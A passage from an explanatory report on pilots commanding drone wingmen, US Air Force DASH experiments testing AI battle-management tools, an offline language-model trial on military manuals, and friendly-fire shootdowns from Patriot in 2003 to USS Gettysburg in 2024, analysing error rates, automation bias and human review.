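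All three F-22 trials paired one pilot with one drone. They showed that the radios, software and aircraft work together, which engineers had to establish first, but not how the pilot's workload grows when two drones need attention at once.

### Helmets, sounds and vibrations

At the Farnborough air show in July 2026, the British defence company BAE Systems presented Project Intuity, a prototype helmet that projects information onto the pilot's visor. According to Military Times, BAE says the visor has twice the display area of current helmets. The helmet also tracks the pilot's head and plays sounds that seem to come from a particular direction. BAE could add eye tracking later, but has given no date for putting the technology into service.

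The Apache study gives some support to the idea. Two gunners said they would have looked outside more if their helmet displays had shown them the outside scene. A sound from the direction of a drone in trouble might also help a pilot notice it, and noticing was the step that caused the most delay in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. But a helmet display can cause problems of its own, such as Apache pilots' headaches, and a larger display leaves more room for clutter. BAE says its helmet will filter the information, but the pilot would then depend on the filter to show the drone that needs attention.

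Touch is another way to alert operators to threats. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 students and researchers to watch an autonomous car or drone as other vehicles closed in on it. Watching the drone was more work, partly because threats could also come from above and below. A vest that vibrated on the side facing the danger improved participants' ratings of their own awareness without raising their workload, even when the screens were off. Those ratings may reflect confidence more than knowledge, and none of the participants were flying. Fighter pilots wear a suit that squeezes the legs and stomach in hard turns, which could make a vibration harder to feel.

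### Could a pilot command more than two?

The main public source for the claim is Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force general in charge of designing its future forces. In January 2025 he said that the Air Force had expected small ratios of drones to fighters, but that tests and simulations had shown "it's bigger than we thought". He would not give the number, which is classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. Air Force leaders had earlier suggested ratios ranging from two to five drones per fighter.

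Kunkel knew the work from 30 years of flying fighters. He had also been responsible for getting the drone programme funded, as he explains in the U.S. Air Force's *CCA Background Briefing Transcript (FINAL)*. Without the classified results, outsiders can't tell how well or for how long the pilots in those tests managed the extra drones, or what else they had to do.

The other figures are weaker evidence. Jim Taiclet, Lockheed Martin's chief executive, told investors that an F-35 can already control up to eight drones. He was promoting his company's aircraft, and even if the fighter can send orders to eight drones, its pilot may not be able to keep track of them. A 2022 paper from the Mitchell Institute, a think tank tied to the Air & Space Forces Association, recommended six or seven drones for each fighter, but that recommendation was about how many would be useful and doesn't show how many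 a pilot can command.

If flying takes half the pilot's attention, each of eight drones can have only a sixteenth of the total. The fan-out formula suggests that if a drone can work alone for a minute, the pilot could then spend no more than four seconds on it each time. That may be enough to confirm that the drone is still on patrol, but it seems far too short to judge whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile and authorise a shot at it.

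Kunkel attributes the higher number to software that is simpler than the Air Force expected, with "a little bit of AI sprinkled in", and says it has cut pilots' workload. Simple software could well help, because a pilot can learn a few predictable behaviours and order them quickly. But it would also tend to need the pilot's help more often. A pilot might easily command several simple drones on a patrol, then be overloaded when the enemy does something unexpected.

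Pilots may also ask for less information as they get used to the drones. In MOAA's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, recalls that pilots at first wanted to see and control everything, but later would say, "Nah, I don’t need to see that." Watching each drone less frees attention for more drones, which is sensible if the drones are reliable. But pilots may come to watch too little, as Parasuraman's volunteers apparently did when their machine's reliability stayed constant. The Air Force could test for this by making a drone misbehave during a busy mission.

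### A second person to command the drones

Drone command has revived the long dispute over whether fighters need a second crew member. A weapon systems officer doesn't have to fly the aircraft, so in the earlier example the officer could in theory run four drones, while a lone pilot could run two. If both stayed below the 70 per cent limit, the officer could run two drones and the lone pilot could not safely run any.

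The Apache study is the best evidence here for having a second crew member. The gunner could spend more than 90 per cent of the time looking inside the cockpit because the pilot was looking out, and a single pilot can't do both. But gunners also had their own sensors and weapons to manage, and four in five of the pilots said the drone mission required more coordination with the gunner than a normal one.

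The Air Force has chosen to start with the F-22 and expects the F-35 to follow. Both are single-seat fighters, so its first drone commanders will have no second crew member. It has also begun to consider the F-15E and F-15EX, which both have a second cockpit. Since the Air Force planned to leave the F-15EX's rear cockpit empty, putting a drone commander there would require more trained people but no new aircraft. Whether the extra crew member is worth paying for depends partly on how much help the drones need.

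The commander could also work from the ground. *Cockpit or Command Center*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers whether pilots or command centres should direct these drones. A team on the ground could divide the drones among several people, none of whom would also have to fly an aircraft or evade missiles. But the team's orders would have to travel much further, and an enemy would try to jam them. Kunkel thinks a person in a nearby aircraft is less likely to lose contact with the drones, which is one of his reasons for keeping control of them tied to crewed fighters.

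## How well does AI do the work of air battle managers?

An air battle manager decides what to do about each contact, which aircraft or weapon should do it, and what support that will require. In 2025 the US Air Force began testing AI on these decisions in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Companies send programmers to an unclassified office in Las Vegas, where they have about two weeks to build a tool while battle managers try it out in simulated battles.

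DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices. Each experiment in 2025 covered only a small part of them. Most of the published results come from the people who run the experiments. Colonel John Ohlund directs the team in charge, and Deb Henley of Air Force public affairs writes the official accounts. They have released headline figures and few details, but Ohlund has been frank with reporters about the tests' weaknesses.

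### Deciding what to do about a contact

DASH-1, held in April 2025, covered the first of the battle manager's decisions. Given an aircraft, ship or ground unit, the software had to work out which actions were possible, permitted and worth taking. It might recommend attacking a hostile unit, or rescuing or resupplying a friendly one. Four companies and a team of military programmers built tools for American and Canadian battle managers.

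The battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual equipment, then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming*, reports that average decision time fell to one-seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone, and produced three times as many valid answers. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the team, said the software's errors were "on par with human error".

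If he meant the error rate, the software also produced more wrong answers. Suppose people give ten answers in a session and get two wrong. Software with the same error rate would get six wrong out of 30, and somebody would have to spot the extra four.

The battle managers had also practised on one scenario before they used the software. Practice could account for some of the improvement, though it is unlikely to have made them seven times faster. Having half the crews use the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

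### Ten plans in eight seconds

DASH-2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing weapons. In the scenario, friendly aircraft flew into hostile territory, attacked and left. Battle managers could also use Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that a complicated task may need a weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft and a data link, and that finding all of these together is slow.

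Six companies and a military team built tools that listed the available weapons from best to worst, often with reasons. Senior Airman Besner Carranza said the job had taken his crew about ten minutes without them. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people.

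Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, told reporters that staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that AI produced about 400 times as many plans per minute. Ohlund said AI was sixteen times faster in the same experiment. That would mean AI took one minute, so he may have been counting more than the software's running time.

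Claude also said that some of the AI plans would not have worked. *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes an example he gave The War Zone, in which the software matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. The software had left out a factor rather than invented one, so the plan could look sensible to someone who checked only the weapon, the aircraft and the distance.

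His account sounds much less enthusiastic than Henley's, published a few days earlier, but both can be right if the plans people made also had flaws. Neither gave the human error rate. Only Ohlund gave an accuracy figure for a single tool. He said that about 70 per cent of its recommendations were valid and that one change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. That may well be true, but the engineers would have to test the change on new problems, since a correction designed after seeing the mistakes will naturally do well on the same ones.

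Claude blamed the short schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks. He said a real system would get more than two weeks of programming.

### How long it takes to check a plan

If a battle manager needs two minutes to check a plan, reviewing the ten plans that the software made in eight seconds would take 20 minutes. The staff in DASH-2 took less time than that to write three plans of their own, and they already understood those plans.

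The battle manager may not need to review all ten plans. If 70 per cent are valid and the battle manager checks them in order until one passes, the search takes 1 / 0.7 = 1.4 checks on average, or just under three minutes. That is still far quicker than 16 minutes. Software therefore saves much more time when any workable plan will do than when somebody has to compare the options.

Two companies' tools in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions from one tool at two minutes each would take 200 hours. People would look at only the top few, so the software's ranking would rule out most of the solutions before anyone saw them.

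Ohlund describes a shift of this kind in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. A person "in the loop" helps to develop the decision. When the person is "on the loop", the computer makes, sorts and prioritises all the recommendations, and the person makes some final decisions. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the laboratory, says that people will always make the final decision. But a person with that authority can still have little influence over which options the computer shows them.

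Checking the software's suggestions also requires knowledge that battle managers may lack. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs sensors on something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. He valued the software for suggesting options like that, but said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. So he is least able to judge the suggestions that add most to what he knows.

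Better software reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If 30 per cent of plans are flawed and reviewers catch eight in ten of those, about 8 per cent of the plans they accept are still flawed. If only 3 per cent of plans are flawed and reviewers catch the same share, that falls to 0.6 per cent. But people tend to check reliable machines less carefully, which is one form of automation bias. If reviewers caught only a third of the better software's flawed plans, about 2 per cent of the plans they accepted would be flawed.

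Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-network programmes, wants to limit AI to narrow tasks at first. He says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people who know such a task can still tell roughly what the result should look like. A battle manager whose experience is all with aircraft could probably do this when AI chooses one weapon for one target, but probably not when it produces a plan that combines a bomber, a destroyer, a satellite and a cyber attack.

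### The 97 per cent score

DASH-3, which began in September 2025, was the first of the experiments to focus on complete courses of action. A bomber can approach a target from several directions, and each route has its own risks and may need different tankers, jammers and escorts. The software had to work out these combinations and their timings. Six companies and a military team built the tools, and American, Canadian and British battle managers took part.

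The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people's plans, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took around 19 minutes and the machines less than one. Ohlund also said the machines were up to 90 per cent faster, which works out at about two minutes, so the official times differ slightly.

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. He had deliberately set problems outside the battle managers' normal training. Besides planning an airstrike, they had to investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. They had an hour, and the organisers constantly pressed them to decide.

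At least one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. His inexperience can't explain the whole gap, because Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the group also included senior people. The usual networks and performance data are classified, so everyone worked with unclassified substitutes that were unfamiliar even to experienced staff.

The people and the AI tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intentions and spreadsheets of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of it, unlike the best tools. This advantage may not require AI that writes plans, since a simple program that looked up the right missile's figures might have prevented many of the human mistakes. The published results don't include that comparison.

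People at the company with the best tool had put the briefing into a form its software could use by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. The tool's time of under a minute does not include that work. In a war the data would keep changing, so somebody would have to keep doing it.

These conditions probably made the gap wider than it would be in ordinary work. Officials had said that software and people made errors at similar rates in DASH-1 and DASH-2. The software's large lead in accuracy appeared in the experiment that pushed people furthest outside their training. Many of the companies had also gained experience in DASH-2 by then, so better tools may explain part of the change. But a real war would also produce unfamiliar problems, so the 48 per cent is hard to dismiss as a product of the test.

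### The scores of the other tools

The 97 per cent is the best tool's score. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or said how many plans the evaluators graded. The highest of several scores tends to overstate a tool's ability, because luck helps decide which tool comes top. Suppose seven tools are equally good, each producing valid plans 90 per cent of the time, and the evaluators grade 30 plans from each. There is about a three in four chance that at least one tool will get at least 29 right, a score of 97 per cent or higher.

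Luck of this kind could explain a difference between 90 and 97 per cent, but hardly one between 48 and 97, so the best tool very probably beat the people on this test. Nobody outside the Air Force can tell whether a typical tool beat them comfortably, narrowly or not at all. An air force deciding whether to buy such software would want to see every tool's score, as well as the best tool's score on new problems.

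A valid plan can respect the fuel limits and use suitable weapons but still lose more aircraft than necessary. The published scores measure how often plans were valid, not how well they would have turned out. Running the human and machine plans against the same simulated enemy would give a better comparison.

DASH-3 also left the weakness that Claude had described largely untested. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. This tested whether a crew could replan around a closed runway, but not whether software would account for cloud blocking an infrared weapon's view without being told. Finney stressed to SIGNAL Media that the scenarios included weather, while Ohlund acknowledged in the official account that it had not been a primary focus.

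Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, in which AI makes something up. The tools worked from a fixed set of data that people had verified, a well-known way to reduce hallucinations. But leaving out the cloud would not have counted as a hallucination, so this result is little evidence of whether the tools made subtle omissions.

The battle managers regarded the software's plans as drafts. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who serves in a squadron of radar aircraft, called some of them "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a foundation. People still had to finish them, and the published times do not include that work. The Air Force intends people and software to work together, but the figures it released for DASH-3 compare people with software and include no score for plans that people finished with the software's help. That score could be lower than the software's alone, as happened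 in an earlier laboratory experiment.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out.

### Joining the steps together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the tasks from the three earlier experiments in a larger test called MASH. One program recommended what to do about a target, then a second matched weapons to those actions, and a third added supporting aircraft and other help. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that the three programs in each simulation came from different companies. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote the software that passed data between them.

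Making the programs work together was useful because it would let the Air Force replace one company's tool without rebuilding the rest. It also gives errors more chances to accumulate. If each step is correct 97 per cent of the time, and mistakes in one do not affect another, three steps are all correct about 91 per cent of the time (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97), and 13 steps about 67 per cent. If each step is correct 70 per cent of the time, three steps are all correct only about a third of the time. These figures are only a guide, because real errors are not independent and a later program or a person may catch an earlier mistake. But they show why a high score on one step can't be used as a measure of performance on the whole job.

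Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and that with the software it could do five or six in that time. Henley quotes him in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* but gives no figures for the other teams. His estimate works out to about ten minutes per tasking, a large improvement but much smaller than the 400-fold difference in DASH-2, perhaps because it includes the work done by people. His team also had a week's practice, which may account for some of the improvement.

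Henley's account of MASH does not include the percentage of plans that were valid. Ohlund later told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends "strongly mirror our previous successes" in speeding up decisions.

Another DASH followed in July 2026. According to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. A Space Force officer or enlisted member led the crew, and the rules on when to shoot changed during the simulation. Henley's article of the same title quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiment focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what an opponent does. Battle managers had to weigh options when none was perfect.

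That is closer to real battle management than matching weapons to a list of targets, but it is harder to grade because two experts may disagree about which risk to take. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part, said the experiment had shown that a well-designed team of people and software can free up a battle manager's attention. The official account includes no measurements of attention, speed or accuracy. The laboratory's software recorded how each trial went, so the Air Force should be able to produce these figures.

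### Language models without the internet

Software that passes a test in an unclassified office still has to work with secret data. Analysts can't send classified pictures or manuals to the best-known language models because those models run in companies' data centres. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), at a Brazilian research institute, therefore tested smaller models that run on a single computer with no internet connection.

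The system uses military manuals to answer questions, after first dividing them into short overlapping passages. When somebody asks a question, it finds the 20 passages closest in meaning, uses a second program to compare each with the question more carefully, and keeps at most five. The language model then writes an answer from those passages and cites them, so the user can look up the original page.

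Dantas and colleagues gave a ten-question multiple-choice test on radio waves and antennas to three language models and to four Brazilian Air Force image analysts, who used the manual. The analysts' normal work includes identifying radars in reconnaissance pictures, which supports battle managers but is a different job. Each model took the test twice, once giving only the letter of each answer and once adding two to four lines of justification.

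| | Correct answers out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26 |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42 |
| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Qwen 2.5, letter only | 8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, with justification | 8 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, letter only | 8 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with justification | 8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1, letter only | 7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, with justification | 5 | 7.4 |

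The system, running Qwen, matched the lowest human score, although the paper's summary says that it "matches the human score". The analysts averaged 9.5, and three of them got everything right. Qwen took 7.1 minutes, against an average of 26.5 for the analysts, but when it had to justify its answers it took 20.3 minutes, longer than Analyst 4 needed for the same score.

An analyst who wants to check an answer needs the justification, so the slower time is a fairer measure for real work. A better computer would reduce the delay. The researchers used a laptop whose graphics chip had too little memory for the two larger models, and much of the delay came from moving data in and out of the chip. The models were also small and far from the best available in 2026.

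Llama, the smallest of the three, got two more questions wrong when it had to explain itself. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in the explanation led the model to choose a wrong answer consistent with it. But with only ten questions, two extra mistakes could easily be chance, and the researchers also used a setting that allowed more random variation when they asked for explanations.

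In a separate task, the analysts wrote a report on a radar or similar target by hand and rated the workload on a version of the NASA Task Load Index that runs from 1 to 7. On average, they rated mental demand at 6.0 and effort at 5.0. These ratings show that the job is demanding, but not that the software helps, because none of the analysts had used it yet. Dantas and colleagues still consider the ratings a strong case for the software. In a planned second stage, the same analysts will write reports with the system's help to test whether it reduces their workload.

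### Starsage talks to fighter pilots

In August 2025, Starsage, software made by the American company Raft, spoke to pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s in the role of a battle manager during a joint exercise. Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* reports that the Air Force and Navy ran the trial, but the only person it quotes is Raft's chief executive, Shubhi Mishra. Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) relies on Fox, so the two reports are effectively one source.

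Pilots checked in with Starsage by radio, as they would with a human battle manager. The software compared their reports with the day's orders and a simulated sensor feed, then announced that enough aircraft were airborne to start the mission. When pilots later asked about threats, it reported a single "heavy" group of five hostile aircraft, using the military radio term for a group of at least three. A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and pilots could ask to speak to that person.

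Counting aircraft against a list and describing a group on a clean display are real but fairly simple parts of the job. They take less judgement than deciding which flight should intercept the group. Fox gives no accuracy score, number of calls or comparison with the human monitor. As Fox describes it, the trial showed that software could hold such a conversation with pilots in several types of fighter.

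Raft makes the larger claim that Starsage identified and responded to hostile formations with 99 per cent success in under two seconds at a DASH event, probably DASH-1, using simulated radar, data link, chat and voice. Raft does not explain what counted as a success. The Air Force kept the DASH-2 and DASH-3 companies anonymous and has published no scores by company, so outsiders can't check the figure. ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication, describes an earlier demonstration between Guam and Nevada in which human operators found the software's speech nearly flawless despite poor audio. That would be useful in a noisy cockpit, but the software must also respond well to the calls it understands.

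Mishra told Fox that decisions that once took minutes now take seconds, and that each pilot could have their own Starsage instead of sharing one human battle manager. Pilots would no longer have to wait while the battle manager helped someone else. But separate assistants could keep two flights from chasing the same target only if they worked from the same picture of the battle and had a way to settle conflicts, and Fox's account does not describe one.

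She also said the January 2025 collision at Washington "never would have happened" if the FAA had had the technology. Faster warnings might have helped. But another transmission could have blocked an AI controller's message as it did the human controller's, and the helicopter's instructor had already said he could see the airliner.

Mishra herself says that people should stay involved in any life-or-death decision. The simulated feed makes it hard to judge how Starsage would support such a decision. If real sensors had labelled a friendly aircraft as hostile, Starsage might have read that label out to the pilots as quickly and clearly as a correct one.

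## What do friendly-fire losses show about automated air defence?

In air defence, friendly fire (a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces) often begins when a person or a computer misidentifies an aircraft. Armed forces relied on software to identify aircraft long before they tested AI planning tools. The main case here is Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

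A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station with a small crew. Its computer tracks the objects the radar detects and classifies each one, for instance as an aircraft or a type of missile. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. In 2003 the computer classified objects by rules that engineers had written.

### How a Tornado became a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Royal Air Force names its crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a board of inquiry's findings.

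The Tornado carried identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which replies to a coded radio signal from a radar. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode before the flight, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the equipment replied to any signal during the mission. It concluded that the IFF had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and that the cockpit might not have shown the fault.

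The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. When the Tornado began its descent towards the base, its flight path matched the computer's rules for identifying an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. The rules were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. The board thought the rules should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

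| What the Patriot crew had to go on | What was happening |
|---|---|
| A symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them | A Tornado was descending towards its base |
| No reply to the encrypted IFF signal | The Tornado's IFF had failed without its crew knowing |
| No unencrypted IFF check, because the battery had not loaded the codes | All coalition aircraft used those codes |
| Little information from other units, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US | The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft |

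The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing both men instantly.

Patriot batteries had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The rules the crew applied therefore depended on how the computer labelled a target, and they were allowed to shoot at the Tornado once the computer had labelled it an anti-radiation missile.

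A person made the final decision but had almost no way to check the symbol. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. This training taught something close to automation bias, a habit people usually fall into on their own. The board thought if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

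The Cove, an Australian Army website, attributes the loss to several problems occurring together, with no single cause, but some fixes look more valuable than others. The board concluded that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. Loading the unencrypted codes would have helped only if the fault had left that part of the Tornado's equipment working. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure, neither of which requires a better classifier.

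### The Hornet

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq after the system reported a ballistic missile. The Register (2004) reports that the pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and was killed instantly.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the missile track was false, possibly caused by interference between Patriot radars. After the Tornado loss, crews were keeping their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When the false track appeared, a headquarters ordered crews to ready the launchers as a precaution. The software was still in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

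If Scharre is right, this was mode confusion, because the people who gave and carried out the order did not realise that it would start an attack. The Defense Science Board's public summary is less specific and warns that the evidence is often too limited to establish the exact causes of these incidents. The full report is classified.

In the same war, the crew of a US aircraft made the opposite mistake and fired on a Patriot battery, believing it to be an enemy missile system.

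### Four errors in 41,000 flights

During the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With over 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, even a very small error rate could produce several false alarms.

If the software wrongly marked one in 10,000 of the war's 41,000 friendly flights as a missile, it would make about four such errors. If it also recognised all nine real missiles, it would raise about 13 alarms, nearly a third of them for friendly aircraft.

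| Friendly flights marked as missiles | Number in 41,000 flights | Share of missile alarms that are friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

The system in the middle row is 99.99 per cent accurate on friendly aircraft, but a crew that acted on one of its alarms would still have almost a one in three chance of firing on its own side. Alarms for anti-radiation missiles may have been even less reliable. The board's summary does not mention any real ones, and if Iraq fired none, every such alarm was false.

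Patriot hit two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,500. The software's error rate was probably higher, because crews may have held their fire on others it misclassified.

About 60 Patriot units were deployed, so each flight also gave the system many chances to make a mistake. If each unit had observed each flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. At one error per million observations, the system would have marked two or three friendly aircraft as missiles. The real number of observations is unknown, but the board also says it could be in the millions.

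By the same arithmetic, the lack of an IFF reply is poor evidence that a track is hostile. If IFF failed on 1 per cent of friendly flights, 410 friendly flights would have sent no reply over the war, compared with nine missiles. About 98 per cent of the tracks that didn't reply would therefore be friendly. The 1 per cent is invented for the example, but the board reports that encrypted IFF performed "very poorly" in Iraq and in many earlier exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

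An average error rate also doesn't show how much the risk varied between flights. Most of the 41,000 flights probably looked nothing like a missile. The risk was concentrated in the few aircraft that were descending towards a battery without a working IFF, and planners could have reduced it by routing returning aircraft away from the batteries.

Making the software slower to report a missile would also have been risky. The Defense Science Board counts eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Planners feared chemical warheads, so they could not treat a missed missile as a minor error. The board thought largely automatic operation would be necessary under heavy missile attack but did not suit a threat of nine missiles in a month. It recommended giving operators more control, repairing the IFF, setting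 up safe return corridors and sharing a better picture of the airspace between units.

### When the computer was right

More operator control helps only if the operators read the situation correctly. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. This was not friendly fire, because the airliner was neutral, but the crew faced the same task of identifying a radar track.

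The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and controls the weapons, correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and some believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had only a few minutes to decide. Navy investigators concluded that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously interpreted the data to fit that expectation. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was watching the same airliner and judged that it was not a threat.

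The crew misread the data, but engineers could have designed the equipment to make such mistakes less likely. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so somebody had to read its height at intervals and compare the numbers. The crew may have identified the airliner as an F-14 because the IFF equipment was picking up an Iranian military aircraft at the airport where the airliner had taken off. An operator had apparently left the equipment pointed there.

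On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The weather was clear and the F-15 pilots had flown past for a closer look, but they mistook the Black Hawks for Soviet-built Hind helicopters, which Iraq operated. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on small wings, which made them look more like Hinds.

Crew members on the US radar aircraft controlling the area knew that Black Hawks were flying there and had earlier marked them as friendly on their screens, but nobody warned the F-15 pilots before they fired. The helicopters were using the wrong IFF code for that area and a different radio frequency from the fighters. The F-15s' encrypted check also failed to get a lasting friendly reply, and investigators could not fully explain why.

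Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, argues in *Friendly Fire* (2000) that each group had gradually adopted habits that suited its own work but no longer fitted what the others were doing. The Army and Air Force crews each assumed that somebody else was keeping them apart. The loss is strong evidence that a trained person can see a target and still fail to catch a wrong label. The pilots saw the helicopters themselves but misidentified them, perhaps because they expected hostile ones.

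### The cruiser that fired on its own carrier's jets

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the ship targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

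The carrier group had attacked the Houthis in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded sooner than expected with drones and missiles. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours. The cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s still in the air appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the ship then identified them as anti-ship cruise missiles.

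Gettysburg's IFF had failed intermittently for weeks before the shots in 2024. The sailors on duty did not know it was down that night, so they had no reason to doubt what it showed. The ship had to reduce its radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before it fired, and the radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems too. In 2003, the Tornado's crew had also been unaware that their own IFF was not working.

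Some correct information did get through. A military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch then gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

Investigators found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given everything he could have known. They also criticised the crew's training and lack of practice with the carrier. The two ships had operated together on only seven of the previous 45 days. A Navy officer told The War Zone and other reporters that the IFF software problem also affected other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

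U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It leaves out the faulty IFF and data link, which gave people a false picture that they then failed to question. Someone who read only that summary would think the failure was purely human.

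### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15Es during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), released that day, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It did not specify what had shot the jets down.

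Unnamed sources soon attributed the shootdowns to a pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 is believed to be responsible. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 may have launched three missiles as Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Central Command declined to comment on the aircraft's role during the investigation.

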